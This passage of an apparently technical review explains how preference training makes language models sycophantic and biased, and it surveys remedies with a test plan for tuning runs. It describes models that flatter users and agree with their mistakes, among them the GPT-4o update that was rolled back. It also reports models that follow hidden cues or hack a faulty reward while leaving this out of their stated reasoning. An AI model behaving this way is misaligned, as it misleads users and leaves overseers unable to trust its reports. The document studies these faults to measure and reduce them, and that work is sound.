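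They also showed how little data it takes to create such a preference. A reward model trained without any lists in its data preferred an answer with a list 51% of the time. When they added enough pairs favouring lists to make up 0.7% of the data, this rose to 77.5%.

Training a language model with DPO then increased its use of both lists and bold type, even with the reward model that had been trained on neither. That reward model slightly preferred bold type, but adding a list barely changed its score when the rest of the answer stayed the same. The covariance may explain this, because it compares whole answers. If a model's better answers also tend to contain lists, lists will become more common even when the reward model doesn't reward them.

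A reward model can also exaggerate the preferences in its training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that when only one of two answers was structured, human raters chose it 65.5% of the time. That rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.64, which with $\beta = 0.2$ would raise a trait's share from 40% to 94%. They then rewrote answers to increase their length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, these features correlated +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, so the reward model gave higher scores to some features that people, on balance, mildly disliked.

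Some newer reward models penalise long answers instead of favouring them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art, on school mathematics problems. The oldest model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.

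All five reward models penalised hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and all five preferred wrong answers without the phrase to wrong answers with it. The questions had known answers, so the result may not hold for moral advice, where doubt is often appropriate.

Not every expression of uncertainty lowers the reward, though. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for surface features that a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B favoured. The researchers added a feature to the lower-scoring of two answers, removed it from the higher-scoring one, and checked whether the scores moved as expected. The features they found included padding, polished wording, restating the user's situation, and precise statements of uncertainty such as "80–90% confidence". The list came from only 50 pairs of answers,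 but it suggests that a reward model may penalise plain expressions of doubt while rewarding those that sound expert.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user who should be corrected. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested which of 23 features of an answer predicted people's choices between pairs of answers in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. A reward model trained on human preferences also gave truthful answers higher scores, so it had not learned to reward only sycophancy.

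Agreeing with the user is often right, and researchers have more recently tried to separate deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade answers in three sets of human preferences on how far each answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved it. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one.

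| Type of claim | Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the overall preference as weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. They conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter.

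That conclusion is too reassuring about moral advice. In Chatbot Arena, raters favoured validation more for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Some of these groups may have just over 100 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of about 13 points, but the result is still clearly above zero.

A weak preference in the data can also have a large effect after training. Raters in the first two datasets chose the more validating answer about 59% of the time, excluding ties, which is close to the 60% in the worked example. If a reward model learned exactly this preference, training with $\beta = 0.2$ would raise the share of validating answers from 40% to about 80%. With the Community Alignment figure of 52.5%, the share would rise only to 52%. These estimates are rough illustrations, since raters may have chosen many of the validating answers for being correct.

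Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia measured the reward gap directly. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and for each question collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. As N grew, choosing the highest-scoring of N answers made a language model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others, as the covariance predicts.

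In their tests, a model became more sycophantic after RLHF, even though correction received a higher reward than agreement on most questions. Both can be true because of the factor $p(1-p)$. Suppose agreement has a reward advantage of 0.4 on 35% of questions, where the model starts out agreeing 40% of the time. On the other 65%, correction has the same advantage, but the model starts out agreeing only 10% of the time, so its agreement can't fall much further. With $\beta = 0.2$, training raises overall agreement from 21% to 30%.

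Raters may reward agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest that shared mistakes should have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users rate answers to their own prompts, fits this idea. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and the overall gap is larger in the Anthropic data.

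OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began rolling it back on April 28, after the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Tests had looked good because the small number of users who tried the model liked it.

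A new reward can have this effect even when the main signal doesn't change. Suppose the main signal scores correction 0.3 higher than agreement, while user ratings score agreement 0.5 higher than correction. Training on the main signal alone reduces agreement. Training on an equal mixture of the two increases it, because agreement then scores 0.1 higher. OpenAI changed several things at once, however, so the incident doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

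### Biases that raters did not ask for

A trait can earn a higher reward even if no rater prefers it. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's quality $q$ and the trait, $r = a\,q + b\,g$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g,r) = a\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,q) + b\,p(1-p)$$

The first term is the extra reward that comes from the trait appearing in better answers, and the second is the direct reward for the trait. If $b$ is zero but answers with the trait score 0.4 more on average because they are better, the trait's share still rises from 40% to 83% with $\beta = 0.2$.

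Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, demonstrated this with a model whose better answers also tended to contain an irrelevant bias. Preference training reinforced the quality and the bias together, and the share of answers containing the bias rose from about a fifth to nearly all. When biased and unbiased answers were about equally good, selection by reward did not increase the bias. Independent reward models that slightly disfavoured the bias still increased it when selecting among the original model's answers, because the biased answers were better in other ways. The researchers created the link between bias and quality deliberately, and say it is an open question whether the problem arises in ordinary training.

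Weaker links do occur naturally. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average. A reward for brevity could therefore also encourage endorsement. But in a separate experiment, they penalized length during training and found no significant change in sycophancy, so the link may be too weak to matter much.

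The direct reward $b$ can also come from pretraining, as in the reward models that Christian and colleagues studied. Of the ten words that the Gemma-based models scored highest as answers to what the greatest thing ever is, an average of five were about relationships and none about individual achievement. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. A clear gap remained between one pair of reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 preference pairs. That group deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

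### Do these mechanisms explain omission and yes–no bias?

Raters may prefer cautious advice, so answers that say "no" or recommend inaction may earn higher rewards. None of the studies of preference data or reward models described here measured either bias, so this explanation is a guess. The closest evidence is from Garcia and colleagues, whose participants may have approved of DaVinci-003's reluctance to endorse harm. That would show that they approved of restraint in a few extreme cases, not that people generally prefer inaction.

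A preference for inaction is different from a preference for sounding unsure, so the penalty on hedging doesn't necessarily count against the idea. "No, don't get involved" is cautious advice in confident language, and could score well for both its caution and its confidence.

The other two mechanisms are also possible. A model's "no" answers might come with better reasons, so rewarding those reasons would make "no" more common. A reward model might have inherited a preference for "no" from pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning also remains a possible cause.

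Researchers could test the reward model directly with the four versions of the roommate dilemma. For each version, they would write a "yes" and a "no" answer with equally good reasons and subtract the "yes" answer's score from the "no" answer's. Let $n$ be the extra reward for the word "no", $o$ for inaction and $h$ for helping.

| Question | Extra reward for "no" |
|---|---|
| "Do you leave the call?" | $n + o - h$ |
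| "Do you stay on the call?" | $n - o + h$ |
| "Do you stay with your roommate?" | $n - o - h$ |
| "Do you go and join the call?" | $n + o + h$ |

The average of the four is $n$. Adding the first and last, subtracting the middle two and dividing by four gives $o$. The test would require many dilemmas, but reward models take little compute to run and no further training is required.

The effect might be hard to see in human preference data. With $\beta = 0.2$, a reward gap of only 0.17 would raise the share of "no" answers from 50% to 70%. Raters would need to choose "no" just 54% of the time to create that gap. Distinguishing 54% from an even split would take about 540 independent comparisons. A large bias in a tuned model could therefore come from a preference that few raters would notice in themselves.

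### When raters penalise a bias

The same mechanism weakens a bias that lowers the reward. If answers with the trait score 0.6 and the rest score 1.0, training with $\beta = 0.2$ reduces the trait's share from 40% to 8%. Sun and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B directly about racial stereotypes, and it agreed with far fewer of them after tuning, probably for this reason.

The average reward can sometimes favour correction even when raters choose agreement more often. Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over an ordinary correction 60% of the time, but over an exceptionally clear correction only 1% of the time. If one correction in ten is that clear, agreement wins 54% of all comparisons. The average reward still favours correction by about 0.09, because a 99% preference implies a much larger reward gap than a 60% preference. Better corrections in the data can therefore reduce sycophancy even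 if most raters still slightly prefer agreement.

Raters can only penalise what they can see, however. A stereotype stated outright is visible in a single answer, but yes–no bias is not.

A penalty can also push a model past the neutral point, as apparently happened with length in the newer reward models. Suppose a model writes "his" in 70% of sentences about electricians and the reward model scores those answers 0.4 lower. With $\beta = 0.2$, the share falls to 24%, so the model leans toward "her". An even split would require a gap of 0.17, which raters who object to the stereotype have no way of knowing.

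## Changing the training, and checking that the change worked

A remedy can make a model rely less on an irrelevant cue or make it more open about relying on one, but most remedies achieve mainly one of these. Researchers have tried changing the reward, the model's internal activations, the training data and the prompt.

### Showing the reward model what the text hides

A reward model can't penalise the use of a cue that a response doesn't mention. Ferreira and colleagues therefore compared each response to the original prompt with one response to a counterfactual prompt, which lacked the forbidden solution or the occupation. If the comparison suggested that the cue had influenced the answer, they added a confession, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK", to the original response before scoring it. The reward model already penalised such admissions, so it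 needed no retraining.

They tried two rules for when to add the confession. The broad rule adds it whenever the original and counterfactual answers differ. The narrow rule adds it only when the original answer is the one the cue favours (the correct option in Math Book, the stereotyped pronoun in BiasQA) and the counterfactual answer isn't. The broad rule works even if nobody knows which answer the cue favours, but it also flags random switches between wrong answers.

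The table shows the results of DPO with the larger reward model, using each model's single most likely response.

| | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO, broad rule | DPO, narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book: effect of the solution (points) | 18.1 | 23.9 | 24.4 | 18.6 |
| Math Book: acknowledgement | 1.6% | 4.3% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Math Book: unfaithful responses | 24.8% | 27.2% | 28.3% | 23.6% |
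| BiasQA: effect of the occupation (points) | 4.8 | 17.6 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| BiasQA: acknowledgement | 26.3% | 25.8% | 31.2% | 29.5% |
| BiasQA: unfaithful responses | 13.7% | 20.8% | 10.7% | 12.3% |

In BiasQA, both rules nearly halved the effect of the occupation compared with ordinary DPO, but the effect was still about twice as strong as before DPO. In Math Book, only the narrow rule helped. Acknowledgement rose a little in BiasQA and fell in Math Book, so the method mainly reduced reliance on the cue.

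This is because Ferreira and colleagues add the confession whether or not the response already contains one, so the model gets no more reward for admitting that it used a cue than for hiding it. In the earlier invented example, a model copied the solution in 20% of its responses and mentioned the copying in 15% of those. If a perfect check removes the reward for copying without mentioning it, training with $\beta = 0.5$ cuts copying to 5.6% of responses, but the model still mentions the copying in only 15% of those.

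The narrow rule also worked when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses. Stereotyped answers fell from 72.4% to 57.5%, compared with 51.5% when the prompt named no occupation. Adding the confession to every response had little effect, so the drop came from flagging the right responses.

The method requires counterfactual prompts and extra responses, and a developer has to know which cue to remove. It didn't make the model worse at algebra, where accuracy without the solution was 57.7% after ordinary DPO and 59.7% with the narrow rule. But a single counterfactual response is a noisy check. If a model solves a problem half the time with or without the solution, the narrow rule will flag half of its honest correct answers. Comparing several responses to each prompt would reduce such errors. The benefit also transferred poorly to coding questions, where training on Math Book reduced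 reliance on the supplied solutions by at most 3 points compared with ordinary DPO.

### Changing what happens inside the model

Sun and colleagues had found that a tuned model processed "black" and "white" as colours in word-association prompts. To test whether this caused the stereotyped pairings, they made Meta's tuned Llama 3 8B process the words as racial by replacing their activations in those prompts with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white". Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The substitution worked best in early layers and had almost no effect after layer 18.

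They also fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 431 ambiguous questions, such as whether "white and black" receive the same consideration at work, with answers that treated the words as racial. Training only the first 20 layers reduced stereotyped pairings to 42.3%. Agreement with explicit stereotypes fell from 61.1% to 11.5%, and biased answers on BBQ, a test with questions about people from different groups, fell from 46.5% to 26.4%. Training all the layers cut agreement with explicit stereotypes to 0.5%, but the share of responses without a clear answer rose from 0.7% in the original model to 16.8%. That share was 3.7% when only the first 20 layers were trained.

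These experiments are good evidence that reading the words as colours contributes to the pairings. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the fine-tuned model often began with remarks about racial perspectives, and the scoring would count a response as unbiased even if it never completed the task. A model trained this way might also bring up race when someone asks about black and white paint. Sun and colleagues warn of side effects beyond the few tasks they tested.

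*CogBias* applies a similar idea to cognitive biases in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that were alike except that one encouraged a mental shortcut and the other cautioned against it. They averaged the difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt to get a direction $v$. While the model answered new questions, they replaced its activations $h$ at a chosen layer with

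$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. This technique, called activation steering, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It reduced the share of biased responses by 26% to 32%.

Llama lost less than a percentage point on average across 25 tests of ability. Qwen lost 19.0 points when steered against biases in judgment, such as anchoring, and 10.8 when steered against biases in processing information, such as favouring the option listed first. It lost about a point or less when steered against social stereotypes or order effects in surveys.

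The control experiments weaken the case for steering. Steering in random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions beat them by only 1.6%. A direction learned from one family of biases worked about as well on the others. Much of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than removing a particular bias. The researchers also chose the best trade-offs from 93 combinations of layer and strength, using 100 examples per family, which probably makes the results look better than they are.

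### Training a model to admit a cue or ignore it

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to say when a cue had influenced its answer. They gave the model exam questions with and without cues pointing to wrong answers. When a cue changed the model's answer but the model didn't mention it, they took the model's reasoning from the version without the cue and had Claude 4 Sonnet edit it slightly to acknowledge the cue and end with the cued answer. When the cue hadn't changed the answer, they left the reasoning as it was. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples, which included only two kinds of cue.

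The comparison method was bias-augmented consistency training, which teaches the model to ignore cues. It always uses the reasoning from the prompt without the cue as the target, even when the cue had changed the answer.

They then trained all the models with reinforcement learning, using a deliberately faulty reward for following the cue to a wrong answer. The table gives averages for five kinds of cue that did not appear in either form of fine-tuning.

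| Model | Cue changes the answer | Acknowledges the cue when it does | Silent cue use, share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| Trained to acknowledge | Just over 10% | 43% | 6% |
| Trained to ignore | 2.5% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Original, after faulty reward | Over 99% | 11% | 88% |
| Trained to acknowledge, after faulty reward | Over 99% | 94% | 6% |
| Trained to ignore, after faulty reward | Over 99% | 1% | 99% |

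Before the faulty reward was introduced, training the model to ignore cues gave the better result. Afterwards, every model followed the cues almost all the time, and only the one trained to acknowledge them usually did so.

The reward depended only on the final answer. Acknowledgement probably rose from 43% to 94% because responses that mentioned the cue were more likely to end with the rewarded answer. A reward model that penalises admissions could lower the rate instead. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that later alignment training could undo earlier work on faithfulness, but that the benefits of remedies applied at different stages might also add up.

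Training to acknowledge cues lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 73% to 70%. Before the faulty reward, the model rarely mentioned cues that hadn't affected it (in the earlier notation, $t$ was 0.43 and $f$ was 0.03). By the end, it mentioned a cue nearly every time, and its admissions had become less informative. Early admissions often named the answer it would otherwise have given, while later ones mostly noted that it had received a hint. Turpin and colleagues also warn that teaching a model to discuss such shortcuts could help it discover more of them.

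Consistency training has a longer record against sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan and colleagues (2025) compared training a model to keep its outputs the same with training it to keep its activations the same, and found that both reduced sycophancy equally well. Because the model supplies its own target answers, developers don't need a fixed set of examples that could become outdated.

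The same approach can train models to treat matched prompts equally. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on pairs of politically mirrored prompts. The model's score for treating both sides with similar sentiment rose from 20.9 to 61.5, above Grok 4.1 Fast (47.4) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (40.5). The score rose in all five prompt templates.

Using the model's own answers as targets is also the method's main weakness, because training on a biased answer spreads the bias to other prompts. *Position* (2026), which argues for making consistency a training goal, acknowledges evidence that such training can amplify sycophancy. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) notes that this training can worsen a model's existing misbehaviour.

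When a developer trains a model to answer a moral dilemma consistently across wordings, the choice of reference prompt can determine which answer the model learns. Suppose a model answers "no" both to "Do you leave the call?" and to "Do you stay on the call?" If the developer uses the first answer as the target, the model will learn to stay on the call under either wording. If the developer uses the second, it will learn to leave, which is equally consistent.

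A consistent model may also ignore information that should affect its answer. According to *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), consistency training makes models follow fewer cues without teaching them which ones to follow. In the contaminated food example, such a model might disregard the report that a sensor is faulty.

### Rewarding moral reasoning directly

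*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) trained a model to apply a chosen moral theory. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the action each theory favoured, out of two, in 680 ambiguous scenarios, such as deciding whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. After supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen3-4B-Base the answer format, An and Du used reinforcement learning to train separate versions for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They trained on 119 scenarios where the theories disagreed and tested the models on 50 others without naming any theory in the prompt.

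A model earned 3 points for choosing the action its theory favoured, lost 1 for choosing the other action and lost 3 for an unclear answer. It also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points. An and Du capped this bonus so that vocabulary couldn't make up for a wrong choice. A wrong choice with the full bonus earned 1 point, while a right choice with none of the words earned 3. But a right choice with the full bonus earned 5, whether or not the model's reasoning led to that choice. The method could therefore teach a model to sound utilitarian without making its stated reasons any more faithful.

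The score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the score for deontology from 0.207 to 0.657. Training for virtue ethics did not raise its score above the starting 0.586. These scores exaggerate the differences between the raw shares of matching choices, because An and Du passed the shares through a function that makes the three scores add up to one. With a temperature setting of 0.1, for example, raw shares of 60%, 50% and 50% become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, almost the same as the starting scores. An and Du also reported results from each model's best checkpoint on the 50 test scenarios. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then got worse.

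The order of the options could also have helped, because option A matched the deontological label in 74.7% of the evaluation scenarios. A model that always chose A would therefore look fairly deontological. In the published examples, A is usually the option to refuse or hold back, so training for deontology might strengthen omission bias. Swapping the options and running the four versions of each dilemma would reveal either problem.

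### Asking the model to consider another framing

Someone who can't retrain a model can still change the prompt. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, had tuned models reconsider questions about social groups from the opposite framing. They measured the problem with a framing disparity score,

$$\text{FD} = \text{bias}(P^{+}) - \text{bias}(P^{-})$$

where $P^{+}$ is a set of positively worded prompts and $P^{-}$ a set of negatively worded ones. On BBQ, bias was about twice as high with negative wording. Changing the wording could even reverse the favoured group. In yes–no decisions about people, Gemma 3 12B favoured non-binary people over men under positive wording and men under negative wording.

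DeFrame works in three stages. The model first answers a question and rewrites that question with the opposite framing, so "Who is more rational?" might become "Who is more emotional?" It then uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering fairly. Finally, it revises its first answer to follow the guideline. Across eight models, DeFrame reduced framing disparity on BBQ by 92% on average and bias by 93%.

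Rewriting the question did not account for all of this gain. On questions about disability, Llama 3.1 8B started with a bias score of 7.0 and a disparity of −12.3. Simply asking it to revise its answer changed these to 1.5 and 2.1, and the full method brought both to 0.2. On questions about gender, the full method changed the disparity from −3.9 to −2.5.

The method takes four model calls per question instead of one. The BBQ results also come only from questions that lack the information needed to answer them, so "unknown" is always correct. A model that answered "unknown" to everything would have no measured bias or disparity, but would be useless when the answer was available. Lim and colleagues found smaller gains on open-ended questions, where the share of harmful responses from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 4.7% to 1.7%.

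Prompts can also make a bias worse. In *CogBias*, instructions to avoid bias improved a measure of robustness to option order by 40.5% but reduced accuracy on questions about judgment by 4.4%. Developers should therefore test a new prompt as carefully as they would a new model.

### A test plan for a tuning run

The following tests cover the faults described so far. A developer should run them on the base model and on the checkpoints just before and just after the tuning run.

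1. **Equivalent wordings.** Ask each question in at least two equivalent ways, in every order of the options, and repeat each version to measure chance variation. Add some prompts in which a relevant fact changes, so that a model can't pass just by becoming rigid.
2. **Moral dilemmas.** Use all four versions of each dilemma, as in the roommate example, to separate the omission effect from the "no" effect. Report refusals too.
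3. **Indirect bias.** Use several tasks, such as word association with names, judgments of writers by dialect, and role assignment. Report each one separately.
4. **Cues.** Run the cue test, including some cues that never appeared in training. Count mentions of cues that changed the answer separately from mentions of cues that didn't.
5. **Ordinary usefulness.** Check accuracy, instruction following, length and refusals on everyday tasks. Include questions about social groups that have a clear answer.

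Before training starts, the developer should choose the prompts and decide how large a change would count as success. Repeating the run with at least three seeds would show how much of a change is due to chance. A control run on the same amount of ordinary data would show how much of it comes from extra training of any kind. With ten independent measures, each tested at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to change even if none has.

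The next table gives invented results for two remedies applied to the same tuned model.

| Measure | Before | Trained to acknowledge cues | Trained to ignore cues and wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of equivalent wording (points) | 30 | 31 | 8 |
| Omission effect (points) | 25 | 24 | 23 |
| "No" effect (points) | 20 | 21 | 6 |
| Stereotyped role assignments (50% is neutral) | 75% | 76% | 74% |
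| Answers changed by a cue | 20% | 21% | 4% |
| Cue mentioned when it changed the answer | 10% | 70% | 5% |
| Cue mentioned when it didn't | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| Silent cue use, share of all responses | 18% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary questions | 72% | 70% | 71% |

The first remedy made the model much more open about cues but no less influenced by them. The second removed most of the influence of cues and wording, but the model became even less likely to admit the influence that remained. Neither reduced omission bias or stereotyped role assignment, and a developer who ran only the cue test would have missed this.

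The second remedy leaves less silent cue use than the first, 3.8% against 6.3%. But if a later round of training made both models follow cues half the time, without changing their acknowledgement rates, silent cue use would rise to 15% in the first model and 47.5% in the second. The developer therefore needs to repeat the tests after every further stage of training.
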